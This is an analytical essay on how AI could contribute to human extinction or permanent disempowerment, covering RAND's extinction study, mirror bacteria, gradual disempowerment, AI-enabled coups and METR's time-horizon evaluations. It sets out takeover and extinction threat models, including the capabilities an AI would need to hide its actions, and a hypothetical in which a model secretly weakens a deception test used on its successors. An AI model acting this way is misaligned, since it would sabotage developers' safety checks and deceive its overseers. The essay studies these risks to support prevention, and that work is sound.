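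*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imagined war in which machines make most of these decisions. ("Omnicide" is the killing of all or almost all humans.) Governments program their fleets of armed drones to attack as soon as a rival crosses a certain line, and one automatic response sets off another. Leaders find it hard to reverse the process and would look weak if they tried, and the drones keep fighting as the population dies. No AI system in the story aims to wipe out humanity or follows a long plan, since each fleet carries out its own government's fixed policy. The story illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that it is likely.

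Mirror bacteria could be harder to stop than a pandemic or a war. They are hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, and immune systems might fail to detect them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, an international group of scientists called for a moratorium and a public dialogue in December 2024. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that even a small initial population could spread widely and disrupt living systems irreversibly. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the microbiologist David Relman describes "an ongoing risk of fatal infection" if the bacteria became widespread in the environment. A disease that needs human hosts dies out when it can't reach new ones, but mirror bacteria might live throughout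 natural ecosystems, so avoiding other people might not protect anyone for long.

Nobody can make mirror life yet, and some scientists told the Congressional Research Service that it is more than ten years away and would need a great deal of money. An AI system would not have to do all the work itself. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may pursue mirror life anyway, because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risks, or want a weapon. An AI system might solve one problem that had held these scientists back, and the outcome would not depend on anything the system did afterwards.

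### How hard extinction would be

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI system could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count disasters that left survivors.

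They found no plausible way for an AI system to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions, fallout and "nuclear winter" (years of cold caused by smoke blocking sunlight) would not kill everyone, because people live in too many places.

The team found a pandemic harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But they also thought a combination of engineered diseases could probably be almost completely lethal. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI system would have to find another way to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the team as saying they could not determine whether this was a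 likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

The third hazard was climate change. The team concluded that ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But someone who secretly manufactured enough of certain gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team considered this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

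Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

An AI system would need to take sustained action to stay hidden before the disaster, and being able to operate without maintainers would let it keep acting afterwards. The team thought it would need to keep acting because a pandemic would kill the people who run power stations and data centres while isolated communities were still alive. The computers would then almost certainly shut down before the AI system had finished, so on this account a single act is not enough.

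The need to keep operating seems to depend on the hazard, though. The Sociable lists the team's minimum capabilities for the heating scenario as large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective itself, but not survival without maintainers. This makes sense because the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years and would go on warming the planet after every computer had stopped. An AI system that used them would need a long, well-hidden effort beforehand but perhaps none afterwards. The team also noted that somebody might combine hazards so that each one could be less deadly. That would make each part easier but would require more planning.

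Mirror bacteria might be an exception to Vermeer's claim that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Kalra and colleagues warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, even if the people who ran it meant no harm. In Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, the physician Amesh Adalja argues that a disease alone would probably not end humanity, because the immune system is a broad defence and some people would be resilient. This common reason for optimism about pandemics may not apply to mirror bacteria, which immune systems might not detect. However, nobody has shown that irreversible disruption of the living world would lead to human extinction.

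The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) makes a different objection, that the RAND study set too high a threshold. It points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. An AI system that took control this way could then cause human extinction by any means and at any speed.

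The Netherlands is a good example of conquest, but it doesn't show that a single attack is enough to gain lasting control. Germany ruled the country because its army occupied it. The occupiers had to govern against a resistance movement for five years, and they lost control when Allied armies defeated them. An AI system that frightened people into surrender would face the same long struggle to keep control.

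### Whether survivors would recover

A disaster could also be permanent without killing everyone, if the survivors could never rebuild. The philosopher Toby Ord counts unrecoverable collapse as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe, according to the EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*. But Ord thinks humanity would probably recover, and points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that peoples founded civilisations independently several times, and that survivors today would also have domesticated plants and animals and the materials in ruined cities. The researcher Haydn Belfield concluded in a book chapter that both extinction through collapse and unrecoverable collapse are unlikely, according to Belfield's comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video from the channel A Happier World.

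In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez studied whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She thought this exceedingly unlikely if half the world's people died but buildings, roads and the climate were unharmed. She still thought it very unlikely if 90% died amid severe damage and a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

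Her main reason is that survivors would be spread out. Suppose 8 million people are left, and each group of them has a 99% chance of dying out, whatever its size. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each group:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | about 0.03% |
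| 100,000 | 80 | about 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | about 92% |

The calculation is the same as for the repeated contest, except that humanity now needs only one success. Rodriguez finds the last two rows implausible because she doubts that a group of 100,000 or more would have such poor odds.

Having many separate groups protects against extinction only if the groups fail for separate reasons, as when a drought ruins one region and spares another. If there is a 10% chance of something that kills every group, such as mirror bacteria in soil and water all over the world, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, even with 800 groups. An AI system that searched for survivors would also threaten every group. It therefore matters a great deal whether the system could keep running after its maintainers were gone, because if it couldn't, the scattered groups would face only local dangers.

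Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent five to ten hours on how people would survive the first years without modern food, water and power, relying on popular books, newspapers and interviews with experts. She left out the chance of a second catastrophe and of centuries of stagnation ending in extinction. She was unsure whether groups of survivors would avoid one another for fear of infection until each became too small to last. The RAND team also worried that a much smaller humanity would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

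History is only a rough guide to recovery. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, most Greeks had no writing for about four centuries, until they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. A worldwide collapse might leave no neighbours who had kept the skills that survivors lost. Unlike the early Greeks, survivors today would have books and machines to learn from, but they would also have much less coal and oil within easy reach.

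Even a full recovery might leave humanity with worse prospects. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* separates the chance of recovering from the chance of a good long-term future after that:

$$P(\text{flourishing} \mid \text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{catastrophe}) \times P(\text{flourishing} \mid \text{recovery})$$

Researchers have written a fair amount about the chance of recovery and hardly anything about the chance that the new civilisation would then flourish. Suppose the first is 95% and the second is 80%. The chance of both is then 76%. If scarcer fuel or harsher politics reduces the 80% to 50%, the combined chance falls to 47.5%. A single disaster could therefore permanently reduce humanity's chances of flourishing even if people rebuilt everything it destroyed.

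### One act that changes later AI systems

An AI system could also leave its successors to cause the lasting harm. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR raised a concern about sabotage at AI developers, which is outside its two main threat models. The concern is that if nobody detects and repairs the damage, people may be less able to reduce the risk of a takeover later.

Suppose a developer uses one model to help test the next. The older model spends a few minutes weakening a test so that it no longer reveals a certain kind of deception, then does nothing further. Over the next three years, the developer releases several models that passed the weakened test, and one of them tries to take power. That model has to sustain the attempt, but the older model made it possible by acting only briefly. The change may not have been meant to enable a takeover, since an honest mistake in the same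 test would have had the same effect.

This example involves at least as much sustained action in total, but a different system carries it out. Today's model doesn't have to run a long campaign itself, so a developer who checks only whether it could run one would miss the danger.

A single act can't adapt to what people do next. Developers rewrite their tests, train new models and re-examine old results with better tools. A planted flaw would have to survive all of this, much as an AI system in power would have to survive repeated attempts to remove it. The flaw would last longer if it weakened the checks most likely to expose it.

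METR chose not to assess sabotage of this kind for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it had done so for GPT-5. Deciding which kinds of sabotage to include had become increasingly hard, and METR thought a convincing assessment might require much closer work with the developer. Its other conclusions relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI had said that it did not depend on the model for critical safety work, and that the model could perform security-critical functions only with some human oversight. Such assurances give less reason for confidence as developers hand more of the safety work to their models.

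### Whether a disaster makes the next one less likely

A brief disaster that humanity survives may still affect whether people keep control of AI systems later. Many people hope for a "warning shot", a limited incident that alarms people into preventing a worse one. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a scale of five warning levels for loss of control. At level 3 the situation is serious but people can still correct it. At level 4 they may start to lose that ability, because the AI system may be hiding its actions and working against safety mechanisms, so a warning is most useful before then.

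Some past disasters and near-disasters led to stronger controls. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments into setting up a direct line between their leaders and signing a treaty that banned most nuclear tests, both within a year. The bank failures of the Great Depression led the United States to insure people's deposits and regulate banks more strictly.

But the Depression also helped destroy German democracy. Mass unemployment drove voters to parties that wanted to end democracy, and in February 1933 the new government used a fire at the parliament building to justify suspending civil liberties. The fire killed nobody. It had much of its political effect because the government was already looking for an excuse to act and the weakened institutions could do little to resist.

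For similar reasons, an AI disaster could lead to legal reform or to greater reliance on AI. After the one-hour outage, the country still has courts, engineers and a parliament, so it holds an inquiry and changes its laws. Suppose instead that the outage had destroyed the government's records and officials had blamed a foreign attack. They might have handed more of the country's defences to AI systems to respond faster next time. That would make a later loss of control more likely, even though the first agent had only made a mistake.

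Preparation may decide which of these happens. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to handle a "robot insurgency". The participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan before the crisis. A government that can quickly establish what happened is less likely to blame the wrong culprit.

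The possible benefit of a warning shot is also smaller than the possible harm if the later risk was low to begin with. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI systems. A warning shot can reduce that by ten percentage points at most, but a disaster that wrecks the institutions able to resist could raise it by far more. If a disaster were equally likely to cut the risk to 2% or raise it to 30%, the average risk would be 16%, compared with 10% if there were no disaster. These figures are illustrative, but they show why waiting for a warning shot or welcoming one would be reckless.

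People sometimes act before a disaster happens. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, although it has never harmed anybody. Governments have been slower. In July, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had not yet set out policies on it and that few people outside specialist circles knew about it. Kalra and colleagues think that there would be few reliable early signs of the danger and that reacting afterwards may be impossible. The first disaster from a hazard like this could kill everyone, and we can't learn from history how often that happens, because nobody would be left to record it.

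### Extinction without an AI in power

Suppose an AI system starts a pandemic that kills everyone, then stops running a few weeks later when its electricity fails. Humans have permanently lost their influence over the future, but no AI system holds power.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction and permanent disempowerment each need their own evidence. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail, even though people live in many different places and conditions. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose every realistic way of regaining their influence.

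Extinction would meet the literal definition of lasting disempowerment, because no one would be left to influence anything. If it counts, and if a single act can cause it, then lasting disempowerment does not always require sustained adaptive action by an AI system. The evidence that a single act can cause extinction is still thin. Nuclear war looks insufficient by itself, it is unresolved whether a pandemic would be enough, and mirror bacteria do not exist. If the claim that sustained action is required covers only AI systems that hold power over living people, these hazards are not counterexamples, because a disease or a hotter climate can't govern the people who survive it.

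The distinction also affects which AI systems we should expect to cause extinction. A system that pursues lasting power has a reason to keep its human maintainers alive until machines can replace them. A malfunctioning system that does not act to preserve itself has no such reason, and neither does a person who uses an AI system to try to kill everyone.

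## Permanent loss of human influence without one AI's sustained effort

In the slow takeover, the AI systems shared an aim that nobody intended, and they stopped parliament from switching one of them off. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence just as completely without AI systems sharing such an aim or resisting being switched off. Companies and governments would hand work to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. The loss would still take years, but no AI system would have to pursue it.

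### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people in order to work at all. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

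In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee for wages, and buyers pay for it with their own wages, so none of them has to care about the others. If AI systems did nearly all this work more cheaply, most people would lose both their bargaining power as workers and the income that makes companies want to serve them.

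States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to educate them and give them some say, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring democracy two generations later. They contrast these countries with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

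Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so culture has depended on people. An ideology that ruined every community that adopted it would eventually run out of believers. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even after it ran out of human believers.

Employers may start to need people less before machines replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop training workers for jobs that AI systems will soon do. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model of an economy that draws part of its investment from workers' savings. In simplified notation, the value today of relying on those savings less is

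$$\mu(t) = \int_t^\infty e^{-r(s-t)}\,\big[c(s) - b(s)\big]\,ds$$

where *c* is the yearly cost of one more unit of reliance, *b* is what workers save out of their wages in return, and *r* is the discount rate. Suppose *c* is $3, *b* is $5 for ten years and then nothing, and *r* is 5%. Workers' savings are worth more than they cost now, but μ is about $21, so it already pays to start doing without them. The model covers finance and not political power, but governments that expect to need their citizens less could reason in the same way.

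### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another may only move the problem from the first to the second. For example, if people voted for a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. If people instead asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials would gain power over what citizens read.

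Companies that profit from replacing people could use their money to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Each success would give them more money and weaken the people who might object.

No AI system has to plan this loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that individuals and institutions could drive the process just by following their local incentives. A manager who buys an AI system to cut costs does not intend to weaken democracy, and the system only does the job it was bought for.

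*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an AI assistant helped one user in a simple grid world shared with a bystander. The help reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated settings, depending largely on how the researchers defined helping. A grid world is a poor model of a country, but the result shows that an assistant can disempower someone without aiming to.

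A single AI system could also bring about the same outcome. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a system that aims to improve human welfare might find it worthwhile to leave people with formal authority but no real power, even without competition. Gradual disempowerment is therefore one of several ways to reach this outcome, and some of the others involve an AI system acting deliberately.

### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

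*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive catastrophe is a large, abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. The trigger could then be a fairly modest shock that a healthier society would have survived.

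The one-hour outage could be a trigger of this kind. The same action by the agent would cause single-incident damage in one country and start a permanent collapse in another, because of the harms that had already accumulated there. Many people and AI systems would have caused those harms, and some of them, such as the criminals, would have pursued their own aims for years.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people may keep losing influence while the economy grows. This loss does not require a triggering event, and there may never be a sudden collapse.

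AI researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow scenario and a sudden one. In the slow scenario, AI systems get better and better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and these goals gradually diverge from what people wanted. For example, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to understand.

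In the sudden story, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because being useful helps them gain influence. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack creates a moment when society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, and people can't get rid of them afterwards. The systems may not need a joint plan, since the same crisis gives each the same reason to act.

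The sudden story requires AI systems that can wait for an opportunity and recognise it. The slow one may also require more than simple tools. A comment on a summary of the debate over Christiano's post, headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, objects to reading the slow story as one about systems that pursue no goals. A system that keeps finding new ways to lower the number of reported crimes is adapting to obstacles, even if it is not trying to rule anyone.

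### A ministry that cannot take its work back

A ministry pays a country's pensions and benefits and employs 10,000 caseworkers. It starts giving AI systems tasks that would each take a caseworker less than an hour, such as checking a payslip, drafting a decision or answering a complaint. Thousands of copies run at once. Each copy shuts down when it finishes its task and keeps no memory of it, and ordinary scheduling software gives the next task to a new copy.

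Payments become faster and more accurate, so the ministry stops replacing caseworkers who leave. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck, and remove it, once machines can decide quickly.

Officials who sign decisions drafted by an AI have not necessarily lost their influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, holds that whether deferring to an AI system is disempowering depends on effects such as whether people end up with a distorted view of reality. An experienced caseworker can recognise a bad draft and overrule it, but a successor who has never decided a case may have nothing to compare the draft with.

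Suppose a share *q* of the experienced caseworkers leaves each year, and each who remains could train *m* newcomers a year in an emergency. The number of caseworkers needed to do the work by hand grows by a share *g* each year, because rules that AI systems help to draft can be more complicated. If the ministry could keep paying people for *T* years by makeshift means, such as repeating last month's payments, the last moment at which officials could take the work back in time is

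$$t^* = \frac{T\,\ln(1+m)}{\ln(1+g) - \ln(1-q)}$$

years after hiring stops. With 15% of caseworkers leaving each year and two newcomers trained by each one who remains, the formula gives:

| Growth in the work | Makeshift payments last one year | Makeshift payments last two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 years | 13.5 years |
| 8% a year | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |

Nobody in the ministry would notice that date, because payments would go out normally before and after it. Officials could still dismiss the AI systems afterwards if the country accepted several years of missed pensions. A country that could manage for longer on makeshift payments would have more time to decide.

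Later the minister asks what would happen if the ministry went back to human caseworkers. AI systems prepare an honest estimate that millions of people would go unpaid, and the minister drops the idea. Neighbouring ministries can't lend experienced staff because they have cut theirs too.

Budgets and retirements keep this process going. The finance ministry rewards savings each year, managers renew the contract, and experienced people leave. The files and rules outlast every copy of the AI, so the ministry keeps information that none of its AI systems retains. When complaints rise, managers buy a better model. The ministry as a whole therefore acts and adapts for years, although no AI system in it works for more than a short time and nobody wants the eventual result.

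But benefit claims are unusually easy to divide into short tasks. Designing a pension reform or commanding an army is harder to divide, because later decisions depend on a detailed understanding of earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines become better alternatives to people in almost all roles. Some of those roles would probably need AI systems that can handle long tasks, even if no system used that ability to seek power.

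### Ownership and votes

People would still have legal rights after AI systems took over most work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses the legal status of AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson makes a similar point about property. If wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to humans. Davidson sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI systems own wealth, since an owner can let an AI system manage the money, keep the profits, and still compete.

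This is a good objection to the economic part of the argument, which explains why people would lose their wages much better than why they would lose their property. But people can own property without controlling it. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies, surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking that their money has changed the world. The outcome depends on whether owners can get honest advice from their AI systems.

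Rentier states are a warning about relying on votes and redistribution. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that lives on taxes from AI companies with one that lives on oil, and recommends passing such taxes early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the comparison by listing Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in how the country is run. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong. Oil states therefore suggest that citizens can keep their influence if they secure it before the money arrives.

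Davidson's larger objection is that these pressures would leave some people in charge. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. If developers had solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what people want, Davidson sees little reason for the leaders to compete so hard that they lost control themselves. He guesses that under those conditions all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

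The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects people to voluntarily hand more and more power to AI systems, even if each system does what its user wants. Davidson did find one version more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they already gain from, such as the view that AI systems deserve resources of their own. People who refuse to go along see their share of the economy shrink. This version has too many decision-makers for a few leaders to settle the matter among themselves.

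### When people supply the plan

If power does end up with a few people, they may have worked for years to get it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes several ways in which AI systems could replace people who might refuse to help with a coup. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into systems that the army and government later use. A small group might also have sole access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

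A president who replaces one army unit a year with obedient machines needs patience and has to outmanoeuvre judges, generals and voters, but the president can do this without the AI systems' help. The systems only need to answer questions, write speeches and follow orders on the day of the takeover. A secret loyalty in an AI system has to last for years and survive testing and retraining, but the system can do its normal job until someone uses that loyalty.

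Rulers also die and quarrel, so a successful coup wouldn't by itself make a group's control permanent. The group would have to keep choosing loyal successors, or build AI-run institutions of the kind that *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) describes.

### Whether slow change leaves time

Davidson also argues that people could respond to gradual disempowerment as it happened, because they would understand it better once it had begun and could use AI systems to help them. By contrast, people might notice a coup or a sudden AI takeover only when it was too late.

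Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would limit it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Many of the workers threatened by AI today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

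But the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. The British government used soldiers against them, and a future government might have machines that couldn't sympathise with the protesters. People might also protest too late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers may feel better off during the years when resistance would be easiest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control in armed forces could go undetected until people had given up their authority.

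Countries might notice that humans are losing influence and still fail to prevent it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments agree to limit automation, but any country that cheats gains a decisive economic advantage. By the time the pattern is obvious, switching off the automated systems would cause immediate collapse.

These replies show how people could miss their chance, but not that they probably would. Nobody has measured whether the pressures towards automation are stronger than the resistance they provoke. In the ministry, a strike or a new law in the third year could keep enough experienced caseworkers at modest cost. The argument for gradual disempowerment is most convincing where delegation brings quick benefits and its political harms appear only years later.

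### What would make the loss permanent

The ministry's dependence on AI systems is not permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it. A whole government's dependence would not be either, as long as its people could retrain and recover, even with terrible losses. For the disempowerment to be permanent, something besides dependence would have to prevent that recovery.

Rivalry between countries could keep humans from regaining influence, even if no single AI worked to prevent it. A state that returned to human officials and soldiers might fall so far behind that an automated neighbour conquered it or took over its markets. This pressure would last only as long as the rivalry, which a treaty might end.

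An automated police force could also make the loss of human influence permanent by detecting every serious protest before it grew. It would need very capable AI systems, since people would keep trying new ways to organise. Each system might handle one camera or one message at a time, but the force as a whole would keep acting against people who resisted and adapting to what they did. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the workers could stop them from reversing the change.

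The means of recovery could also disappear. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. If humanity died out this way, the loss of influence would be permanent without any enforcement. But those businesses would have to keep outbidding people for years first, while voters and governments had strong reasons to intervene.

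Lasting disempowerment therefore doesn't require one AI system to pursue a plan for years. Unless a single act causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, it seems to require some process that continues until people can no longer reverse it. Market competition, rivalry between states, a group of ambitious people or many short-lived AI systems could each keep that process going. People can interrupt any of these, but switching off one AI system would make almost no difference, so they may have to change a market or a government.

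## What a short time horizon does and does not rule out

A short time horizon is more reassuring about some outcomes than others. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains the most careful published version of the short-horizon argument, so it is a good case for examining which outcomes the argument rules out and for how long.

### What METR concluded in November 2025

METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To project OpenAI's progress over the next six months, METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had used similarly capable models internally before the release. For each future date, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes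 for April 2026. The 20-hour limit allowed for other ways of doing the calculation.

An agent with a horizon below 20 hours would probably fail more than half the time at recreating an old video game from playing it alone, or at setting up a language model service that survives hardware failures. METR judged such an agent too weak for either of the two takeover routes it considered, faster AI research and rogue replication.

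METR doubted that AI would speed up AI research tenfold because people would still have to check the AI's work. If checking code takes a fraction *r* of the time that writing it would have taken, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*r*, even if the AI writes the code instantly. For example, if checking takes 20% of the writing time, the speed-up is at most fivefold. METR thought checking would take more than 10% of the writing time in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require agents that work with almost no checking.

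METR left out misuse, weapons, most kinds of sabotage inside AI companies, persuasion, the effects of widespread use in society, and alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend).

An accident like the one-hour outage doesn't fit either route, because the agent does no AI research and never tries to run independently. The contractor could have accepted all of METR's conclusions and still lost the backups.

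METR judged that agents with a time horizon below 20 hours were too weak for the two routes, which doesn't imply that agents above 20 hours are strong enough. If an agent has a 30-hour horizon, we lose one reason to be confident that it is too weak, but the horizon alone gives us little reason to expect a takeover.

### How models outgrew the tests

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative. METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 does not directly test METR's projection, which was for OpenAI's models, but it nearly reached the projected April figure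 in February.

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. When an agent solves nearly everything, the fitted curve barely drops over the range of the data, and the point where it would cross 50% becomes a guess. METR had anticipated this limit in its November report, for which it scored a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. Even that agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours on the full set of tasks. A February progress report from METR (2026) described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

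The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore used longer tasks. Faisal reports that it puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week of human work, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes in April would grow to about 52 hours by late November, so a horizon of around 40 hours is close to METR's aggressive projection. The forecast was not badly wrong, but the six months it covered have ended.

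Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. In the same update, METR asked models to design tests that its own researchers could use, and staff judged none of the results good enough, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Faisal also describes the writer Ramez Naam's analysis of the AI companies' own data. At an 80% success rate, Naam found horizons on real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These were 33 and 41 times shorter than METR's chart would suggest.

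METR's earlier point that agents do better on tests than in messy settings therefore still holds. This is somewhat reassuring about lasting disempowerment, because a long struggle against people would be very messy and have no automatic scorer. It is much less reassuring about accidents, because poor judgement makes them more likely.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This conclusion needs rechecking whenever capabilities grow, and at the current pace they grow a great deal in a year.

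### What a constant failure rate would imply

A simple model makes long campaigns look almost impossible. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and is equally likely to fail in every hour of work. Its chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours is then

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/16}$$

This model gives about a 96% chance of completing a one-hour task and an 18% chance of completing a 40-hour task. For a 2,000-hour task, about a year of full-time work, the chance is practically zero. If this model is right, we could stop worrying about takeovers for a long time.

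But METR's data do not fit the model well. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, and METR usually finds a quarter to a sixth. Real agents fail more often on short tasks than the model predicts, and their success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. METR's own type of curve, with the 50% horizon still at 16 hours and the 80% horizon at a fifth of that, gives quite different results for very long tasks:

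| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 92% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 31% |
| 2,000 hours | about $2 \times 10^{-38}$ | about 1.5% |

The two formulas agree exactly at 16 hours and differ by a factor of more than $10^{35}$ at 2,000 hours. Nobody has tested agents on enough year-long tasks to know which is closer to the truth, and both could be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian found that even within METR's existing range, difficulty for AI systems does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. We can therefore infer very little from a 16-hour horizon about a campaign that would take people a year.

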